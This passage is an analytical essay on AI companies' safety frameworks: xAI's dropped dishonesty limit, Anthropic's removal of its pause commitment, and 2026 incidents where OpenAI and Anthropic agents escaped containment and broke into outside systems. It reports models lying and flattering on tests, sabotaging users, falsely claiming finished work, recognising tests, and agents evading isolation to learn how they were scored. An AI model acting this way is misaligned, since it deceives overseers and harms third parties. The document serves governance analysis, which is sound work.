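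Most of the rates below come from xAI's model cards, which are safety reports on its models. The rate for Grok 4 Fast comes from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, and the rate for Grok Code Fast 1 comes from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post.

| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate | Against the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 20, 2025 | 43% | 7 points under |
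| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 26, 2025 | 71.9% | 22 points over |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% | 3 points under |
| Grok 4.1, answering directly | November 17, 2025 | 46% | 4 points under |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning first | November 17, 2025 | 49% | 1 point under |
| Grok 4.20 | April 7, 2026 | 27% (modified test) | 23 points under |
| Grok 4.5 | July 14, 2026 | 0.67% (new grading) | limit dropped |
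| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026, revised August 17 | 1.90% (new grading) | limit dropped |

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, before the limit existed (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It published the limit and Grok 4's score on the same day in August, so it almost certainly knew that the model would pass. Medical researchers fix their stopping rules before the results come in to prevent this. xAI may also have known the score of Grok Code Fast 1, whose card is dated only six days later. It probably set the limit before anyone knew the scores of Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, which came out months afterwards.

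Grok 4.1 came closest to the limit without exceeding it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) does not mention the limit. It says that honesty training "drops the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies", but it reports a higher rate than Grok 4's. Both statements can be true if xAI was comparing Grok 4.1 with an earlier version of itself. The sycophancy rate also rose, from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% or more for Grok 4.1.

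Four scores between 43% and 49% are too few to suggest that xAI manipulated its results to stay under the limit, though readings that bunch just below a legal limit are a warning sign in pollution control. xAI also released a model that scored 71.9% rather than alter the figure.

That model, Grok Code Fast 1, is the only one known to have exceeded the limit. xAI had allowed for exceptions in its framework, writing that the expected benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that it would give only to trusted parties, to help defenders. A coding tool for general sale is very different. Dishonesty still matters in a coding tool, even if the tool rarely has to speak for a politician, because people rely on its account of what it has done when it works by itself. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model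 Card* (2025) describes such a model, which edits files and runs code without help.

A limit can also lead engineers to retrain a model before outsiders hear of it. xAI trained Grok 4.1 to be more honest, and the model's dishonesty rate was 49%. We would see the same result whether the engineers stopped as soon as the model passed or never looked at the limit.

### The case for publishing a number

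xAI deserves some credit here. Most AI companies publish no numerical limit for any alignment property, so nobody can catch them breaking one. xAI's critic could point to a breach within weeks because xAI had published both the limit and the test it used. MASK's creators have released 1,000 of its questions, so outsiders can run the test on Grok themselves.

The most thorough comparison of safety frameworks supports this argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company, including xAI, scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. The researchers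 argue that a stated tolerance lets outsiders see when a company weakens it.

xAI's limit avoids the vague wording, but it falls short of the study's standard in another way. Stelling and colleagues want a company to state the greatest probability and severity of harm that it will accept, and then to derive its test limits from that. A rate on MASK is a test limit with no stated tolerance behind it. The benefits clause weakens it further. The researchers found that most companies keep this sort of discretion over important decisions. They accept that it may be practical when the science is uncertain, but it leaves outsiders unable to predict what a company will do or judge whether it has kept its word.

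### How a limit of 50% could be justified

xAI gave no reasons for its number. In the framework the limit takes up one sentence, followed by a promise of more thresholds. The company could have argued for it in at least three ways.

xAI could have based its limit on how much harm it would accept. Suppose users put a model in situations like those in MASK 100,000 times a month, and one lie in 1,000 seriously harms somebody. A model that always lied would cause 100 serious harms a month. A company willing to accept five should therefore set its limit at 5%, while a limit of 50% implies that the company would accept 50. These figures are invented, but a developer can estimate the number of such situations from its own traffic, and it would at least have to argue about how often a lie causes serious harm.

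It is harder to connect MASK to the risk that xAI used it for, which was loss of control over AI systems. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with" catastrophic misalignment, and a later repost adds that xAI had not replied. The criticism is mostly right. In MASK, a model typically lies for whoever instructs it, whereas the fear about loss of control is that a model will deceive the people instructing it. I would not go quite as far as "almost nothing", because a developer has less reason to trust a model's reports about its own work if the model readily states things it believes to be false.

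xAI later built a test much nearer to that concern. FalseClaimBench checks whether a coding agent claims to have done work that it never did, and Grok 4.5 scored 84% on it, well above the rival models that xAI tested. But the company listed it under coding abilities and set no pass mark. It also set no pass mark for the sabotage tests in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), where the model acted against its user in 14% of scenarios, down from 22% for Grok 4.1.

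A company could also justify a limit by comparison, promising that its model will be no less honest than the best rival model or its own previous one. xAI came close to this in the Grok 4.20 card, where it judged that the model did not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations. Comparisons are easy to make and stop a company from falling behind, but they don't show that the starting point was safe. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can slip across the industry if companies measure themselves against each other.

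Whatever the limit, a careful developer would also allow for error in the test. If MASK's 1,000 questions are a random sample of such situations, a measured rate of 49% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so Grok 4.1's true rate could have been 52%. To be reasonably confident of a true rate below 50%, xAI would have needed a measured rate below about 47%.

Besides sampling error, the score may be affected by test recognition, since xAI acknowledged in the framework that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In 8% of the scenarios in the company's later audit, Grok 4.1 said that it was being tested. If it recognised MASK equally often, and was always honest when it did, its dishonesty rate on the remaining questions was about 53%. Even a small effect would be enough to push a score of 49% over the limit. The calculation is an illustration rather than a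 correction, because the audit used other scenarios and could count only the suspicions that the model stated.

xAI published none of this reasoning. The most likely explanation for the 50% limit is that it is a round number, it means "honest more often than not", and the model already on sale could meet it. For restricted questions about biology and chemistry, xAI set a limit of 1 in 20, which is ten times stricter. There may be a good reason for the difference, since instructions for a weapon do harm more directly than a lie to a fictional reporter, but xAI did not explain that choice either.

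### What became of the number

On December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) reissued the framework to comply with a new California law on AI transparency. xAI kept both the limit and the benefits clause, and again promised further thresholds.

xAI dropped the limit six months later. Its framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 does not mention MASK or give any number for honesty (xAI, 2026). xAI promises to go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable" after allowing for a "margin of security", and says the final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It also removed the benefits clause, which is stricter on paper because xAI can no longer cite a model's benefits to excuse a bad result. But outsiders can no longer tell which results would be bad enough to halt a model, and Stelling and colleagues had already singled out "acceptable",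 among other words, as too subjective.

xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, still runs a version of the test. Musk promoted Grok 4.5 as "maximally truth-seeking", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported the launch on July 8. Six days later SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 gave its dishonesty rate as 0.67%, which the company "tracked as a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

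Much of the fall from 27% may come from a change in the grading. SpaceXAI no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is reasonable in principle, because playing a role isn't lying. But testers often put a model under pressure by giving it a role, so the change could remove a large part of the test, depending on what the grader treats as obvious. The company did not publish a score for Grok 4.5 under the old grading, which would have shown how much the model itself improved. The rate then nearly tripled to 1.90% in SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, and the company did not comment on the rise.

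The scores don't support the suspicion that xAI dropped the limit to let a failing model through. Grok 4.20 had passed easily in April, and Grok 4.5 would have passed a limit of 5% under the new grading. xAI could have tightened the limit without immediately holding back a model, and publicized the change.

One alternative explanation is that xAI, which modelled much of the June framework on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, simply replaced its old text with the code's vocabulary. Another is that xAI wanted to reduce its legal risk. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is a small sum for such a company, but a proven breach would also embarrass it and help anyone who sued. Because a promise to exercise judgment is much harder to break than a numerical limit, a law that punishes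 broken promises gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones. However, xAI kept the number in the version it wrote for the California law, which weakens this explanation. The June framework has no change log, and Stelling and colleagues say that, in general, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate update from a weaker commitment without one.

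## Anthropic's commitment to pause, and its removal in 2026

xAI never explained why it replaced its limit on dishonesty with a promise to use judgment. Anthropic made a similar change to a more important rule and explained it at length. From September 2023 its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to stop training or releasing models that it could not make safe enough. Anthropic removed the commitment on February 24, 2026, and had revised the policy four more times by July.

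The commitment mainly concerned dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon. The employee who led the rewrite argued that strict stopping rules had made it harder for the company to judge its own models honestly. That argument should apply even more to alignment findings, which are easier to explain away than most other findings.

### The rule and its early revisions

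Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised that models with more dangerous capabilities would get the safeguards of a higher level. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank, as it noted when announcing the rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). If its models became dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards, it had to stop. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the commitment in the first version of the policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

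At first, rivals' behaviour could excuse Anthropic from its commitment to pause only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's example was a bad actor building AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, greatly widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. In return, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

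Anthropic changed its testing at the same time. It had promised to test its models every three months and to keep a sixfold safety margin between them and the next threshold. In its log of changes, Anthropic admits that it finished the latest tests three days late and that in one area it had not designed them to establish the margin. The new version allowed six months between full assessments and no longer specified the size of the margin. Instead of fixed tests, it required Anthropic to argue, from whatever evidence seemed best, that a model was well short of each threshold. This is stricter in principle because it puts the burden of proof on the company, but it also lets the company choose which evidence to use.

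Anthropic made two more revisions shortly before Claude Opus 4, its first model released with ASL-3 safeguards. On March 31, 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one, which would have come due at about the time of Opus 4. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels.

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, eight days before the release of Opus 4, and narrowed the ASL-3 standard for preventing theft. Until then, the only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people who wanted a weapon were more likely to trick the model than to steal it. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is awkward. Holden Karnofsky,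 who led the work on version 3.0, later wrote that stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been an unrealistic goal in the time available. If he is right, Anthropic could probably have kept the old wording only by delaying Opus 4 or breaking its own rule.

Opus 4 is also the best evidence that the policy worked. Anthropic could not establish that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards. The company also says the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous requests, and Karnofsky, who is otherwise critical of the old rules, agrees.

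### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to contain the words "a public commitment not to train or deploy". The table compares the old rules with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will not train or deploy it | Anthropic weighs risks against benefits and explains its decision |
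| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept |
| Protection against theft by states | Expected at ASL-4 | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic must show how it has reduced the risk of misaligned goals | No such threshold |
| A model that dramatically speeds up AI research | A separate, higher threshold | The only threshold for AI research |
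| Sabotage by a model | No separate category | A new category, "high-stakes sabotage" |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological only |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic kept most of its internal governance measures, including a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees the policy and a channel for staff to report violations anonymously. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them.

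The new sabotage category is the part of the policy that deals most directly with alignment. It covers models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly act in secret to make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's main example is a model used inside an AI company, which could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not do this. It expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. It does promise to report on its models' capabilities and tendencies and on its monitoring, but no finding about deception, however bad, automatically stops a model.

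Risk Reports cover the models Anthropic sells, and those it uses internally if they pose significantly greater risks. The company must say whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and it promises to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are equally dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

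A report needs outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for AI research, and Anthropic has also cut so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders or its trust decide whether the cuts are that serious.

In an appendix, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them. This is almost exactly how the leader behaves in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where a team can take precautions only up to the size of its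 lead. The commitment doesn't cover the situation Anthropic is most often in, where it has a close rival whose safeguards it doubts.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

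Some of the safeguards were also more than any single company could put in place. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judged that RAND's highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this because it would have kept the promise in name while removing its substance.

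The third reason was what Anthropic called a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the rest carried on, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. The argument also rests on a belief that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front of AI development. That may be true, but Anthropic profits from this belief, and outsiders have no good way to test it.

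Mowshowitz points out that version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold, whereas the exception in version 2.0 allowed it to lower its safeguards only if a rival had reached one or was about to.

OpenAI's exception is closer to the older one. When it revised its framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These are sensible conditions, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several companies have such an exception, a single careless release by another developer can lead all of them to loosen their rules.

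### Karnofsky's argument against costly triggers

Karnofsky supported all of these reasons but added one more uncomfortable for the company. As staff understood the old policy, the higher thresholds would require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so tightly that the effect would be the same.

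Karnofsky did not think a pause by Anthropic would do much good. Some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. Anthropic would also have to justify it while the evidence was still ambiguous, so the public might conclude that the company was raising a false alarm. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore greatly damage the company for little public benefit. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure himself.

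A version of the earlier arithmetic shows the effect. Let *p* be the company's estimate of the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. Let *C* be the loss to the company from declaring this, and *H* the harm, as the company counts it, that the required safeguards would prevent if the model has crossed. Declaring is worthwhile for the company when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be above *C*/*H*.

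Suppose *H* is $10 billion. If the safeguards cost $0.5 billion, the company declares that the model has crossed the threshold when it puts the chance above 5%. If the rule requires a 72-week pause, which would cost $9 billion at the earlier rate of $0.5 billion per four weeks, the company declares this only above 90%. A team that thinks the chance is 50% would therefore report, on the same evidence, that the model had crossed the threshold in the first case but not in the second. Opus 4 fits this pattern, since ASL-3 was affordable and Anthropic applied it while still unsure whether the model had crossed.

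Karnofsky's solution was to separate the description of risk from its consequences. A Risk Report doesn't have to prove that a model meets a standard, so the staff who write it have less reason to understate the risk. He preferred public goals that are hard but achievable to keep up the pressure for better safeguards, and compared them to a runner's attempt at a personal best instead of a world record. Anthropic set such goals in its Roadmap. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters, on October 6, 2026, nearly three months early.

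His account deserves a lot of weight, because employees rarely admit that their company's risk assessments were under pressure. But it is a stronger argument against letting the company make the assessment than against having a stopping rule. Anthropic could have kept the rule and given the decision on *p* to people who do not bear *C*. Karnofsky would reply that the rule would then force a harmful pause, but that objection is about whether pausing is wise, not about honesty.

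Separating the two also moves the pressure from reporting the risk to deciding whether to carry on. A company that can report a high risk without having to stop has less reason to hide it, but it still has to weigh what it gains from release against what it stands to lose.

### How Anthropic judged whether a model had crossed

The old rules left much to Anthropic's judgment. One threshold, for example, was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher who works remotely, and Anthropic's methods for ruling this out included surveys of its own staff. Staff know the work best, but they also own shares in the company and were asked whether a product they had helped build had become dangerous. Outsiders saw little of the underlying evidence, although the non-profit evaluator METR saw the internal evidence on Claude Opus 4's autonomy as part of a later review.

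On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out confidently, and called the necessary assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later.

Anthropic had already done much of what the rule required, though a sceptic will see a company getting rid of a rule just before it took effect. When Anthropic released the previous model, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement. So far, it has continued this practice even though the rule no longer requires it.

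### The thresholds after February 2026

If Karnofsky was right, Anthropic should have found it easier to declare thresholds crossed once doing so had few consequences, but it has kept rewriting the thresholds instead.

Version 3.0 set the AI research threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling the output of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant AI progress. If a normal year of progress improves AI as much as using nine times the computing power would, then two years' progress in one year is equivalent to using 81 times the computing power (9 × 9). Twice as much research effort might produce much less.

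Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include AI's own work, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic must compare the pace with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

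Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools merely offset a slowdown. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut annual progress from ninefold to threefold, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in one year, but the threshold would not apply because the overall pace had not changed. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and in this case progress might just continue at the same speed. This reasoning is coherent, but it also means that a company could depend on AI for most of its research without triggering the external review or the commitment to delay, both of which use this threshold.

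Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. It had covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for one of the few hundred or so leading specialists in the world. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may give significant help to such teams but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models might therefore have met the old threshold. However, Anthropic also lowered the scale of disaster that counts, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it. And under version 3.0, crossing the threshold would have required little of the company beyond extending its existing protections to more uses. A wish to avoid the consequences is therefore a weaker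 explanation for this change than it would have been for one in 2025.

Anthropic does seem to have become more candid. It told readers about the significant help, and it let outsiders criticise it in public when no rule required it to. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material, concludes that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. This finding does not show that the risk was high. But the public rarely saw this kind of disagreement under the old policy, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its report in response.

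In April Anthropic had also given its trust the power to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers. The trust had not used this power by the time of the August report. Mowshowitz thought in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust should at least use it next time.

### The case against the rewrite

Anthropic always reserved the right to change the policy, and critics say this is why nobody should have called it a commitment. Mowshowitz says employees often did. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not back out later. In 2023 someone complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger now says he meant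 only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them.

Both readings of Hubinger's words are possible, but Anthropic benefited from the stronger one. People joined or supported the company partly because they believed it would pause. Habryka adds that the employees involved are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Anthropic's external reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or close family ties to its staff. No company could apply that test to everyone who writes its policies, but the rule shows that Anthropic takes such conflicts seriously when they affect other people's judgment.

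Mowshowitz and Habryka complain that Anthropic made a promise it was never likely to keep, and they think people should trust its future promises less. Neither thinks Anthropic should have kept the rule just because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable, and Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting the change before it had to break the rule.

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the removal of the pause commitment. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included both safety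 researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they agreed more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should have done.

Twelve days later, Amodei defended the company's record in the essay that announced the delay to its next model. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He added that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say how much evidence that would take, so the promise depends entirely on what he and his colleagues come to believe.

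### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, and a report in which Anthropic says the risk is too high and then defends the release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

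Comparing the alternatives changed their minds. If Anthropic kept the commitment and obeyed it, it would fall behind. If it kept the commitment and relied on the exception for rivals, it would have a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They judged the third option, dropping the commitment openly and disclosing more, to be the best. They value the Risk Reports especially because these cover models in internal use. They were also less troubled than others by the loss of the commitment because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

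Their comparison leaves out a shorter pause. Anthropic could have promised to stop for, say, six weeks whenever it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and to publish its evidence during the pause. In the example above, this would cost $0.75 billion, so the company would declare at any probability above 7.5%, instead of only above 90%. Six weeks would be too short to build defences against a state, but long enough for outsiders to examine the evidence. Williams and Freund do suggest other modest commitments Anthropic could have made, such as minimum staffing for safety work and board approval for releases above a certain capability.

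In April Anthropic added to the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in circumstances the policy does not cover. The November delay to its next model showed that it could withstand a pause of about six weeks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at real cost. Six weeks probably doesn't meet that condition, but it is longer than any pause the old commitment produced.

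### Honest revision under pressure

The case shows both honest revision and bias. Anthropic openly announced the most important change, which was giving up the commitment, before it had to choose between pausing a model and breaking its promise. It also gave reasons that many of its critics accept. A company that only wanted to avoid pausing could have kept the commitment and quietly concluded that each new model fell below the threshold.

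The bias shows in the direction of the changes. Since 2023 Anthropic has repeatedly loosened the rules about when it must stop, while most of its stricter new rules concern what it must disclose or who may review it. If it had changed its rules only because of what it learned, it should sometimes have found that a stopping rule was too lax. It has learned since 2023 that its models can recognise tests and that its assessments of them are more subjective than it would like, and it could have taken either as a reason to stop sooner. The pattern is hard to attribute to chance because Karnofsky himself says that the downsides of stopping affected the company's judgment every day.

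His theory could still prove right about the future. If Anthropic declares at an inconvenient time that a model has crossed the AI research threshold as version 3.4 defines it, that will be good evidence that developers are more honest about crossing a threshold when doing so commits them to less. If Anthropic redefines the threshold again as its models approach it, the burden of those commitments was probably never the main problem.

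## OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into outside systems, 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that work through tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. The companies were testing the agents' hacking skills and did not intend them to attack real targets. Alignment findings usually come from contrived scenarios, so developers can argue about whether they matter, but these incidents had real victims. Even so, the companies responded differently. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a new model, while Anthropic said in August that it did not need such a pause.

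### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running internal tests with reduced safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 700 agents joined the attack and that their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

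Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had reached real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the network settings had connected the models to the internet. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says that one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and that two affected companies didn't notice the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September 9.

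Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but most of those runs presumably gave Claude no route to the internet, so the rate doesn't measure how often it would break into a real system if it could. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress also complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and period the review covered, or whether it could rule out further cases.

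How containment failed affects what each company should have stopped. OpenAI's agents defeated the barriers around them, so further training behind the same barriers was dangerous. At Anthropic the barrier was missing, and staff could correct the settings. The evidence about alignment was more similar, since both companies' models had carried on with a task well past the limits people had intended.

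### The rule for "Critical" models

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model that had taken no part in the break-in, had reached "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

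Under the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI needed safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. The framework did not specify those safeguards, but it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had therefore left the most important part of its stopping rule undefined, much as Anthropic had done with its higher safety levels.

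OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter controls, which included isolated test environments and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI probably complied with the literal requirement, which was to specify a standard before it continued. It listed its new controls the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. However, a company that writes its standard when it already has the model can choose one that the model will meet, and outsiders had no earlier version of OpenAI's standard to compare with this one. OpenAI's own account of the burden suggests that the standard was at least demanding.

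The rule concerns a capability, but it also made alignment more important. *Path to Astra* identifies two ways such a model could cause severe harm: criminals could misuse it, or it could take harmful actions nobody had authorised. Unauthorised actions could occur inside OpenAI before any customer had access. OpenAI therefore wanted "a very high standard for alignment", but did not quantify it.

### What OpenAI paused in August

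OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes several halts. Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restarted this work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on August 28, when the new security requirements were in place.

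These halts were expensive, though OpenAI has not published a total cost. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A spokesperson quoted in Fortune (2026) said that the break-in and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by some weeks. OpenAI was also trying to catch up with Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was rebuilding the leadership team in the hope of overtaking Anthropic among business customers.

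In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would revise its safety framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connects the rewrite to Astra's approach to the top threshold. The announced change would extend the rules to training, where the break-in had exposed a gap, and OpenAI had already tightened its practice. Both facts lessen the suspicion that a company deserves when it changes its rules just as a model reaches their thresholds. On September 28, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the new requirements, so its stricter practices were not part of a published rule throughout the period when it made its most important decisions.

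### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, a few weeks after the break-in. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper said that OpenAI had divided the team's work among existing teams and called this streamlining before a share listing. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* put the possible value of that listing at $1 trillion.

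On August 18, the day it published its account of the training pauses, OpenAI denied the newspaper's report that it had disbanded its preparedness team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* says the company had changed only the team's leadership. The article also repeats the newspaper's claim that senior staff in separate teams had taken over areas such as biology and hacking. The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because a company can keep a team and most of its members while giving responsibility for decisions to others.

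The halt threshold depends more on whether the people who assess a model report to someone who needs it to ship. No public document shows whether they do. OpenAI shelved a model two months later, so its staff could still stop a release after whatever it changed in July.

### Why GPT-6 Astra went out

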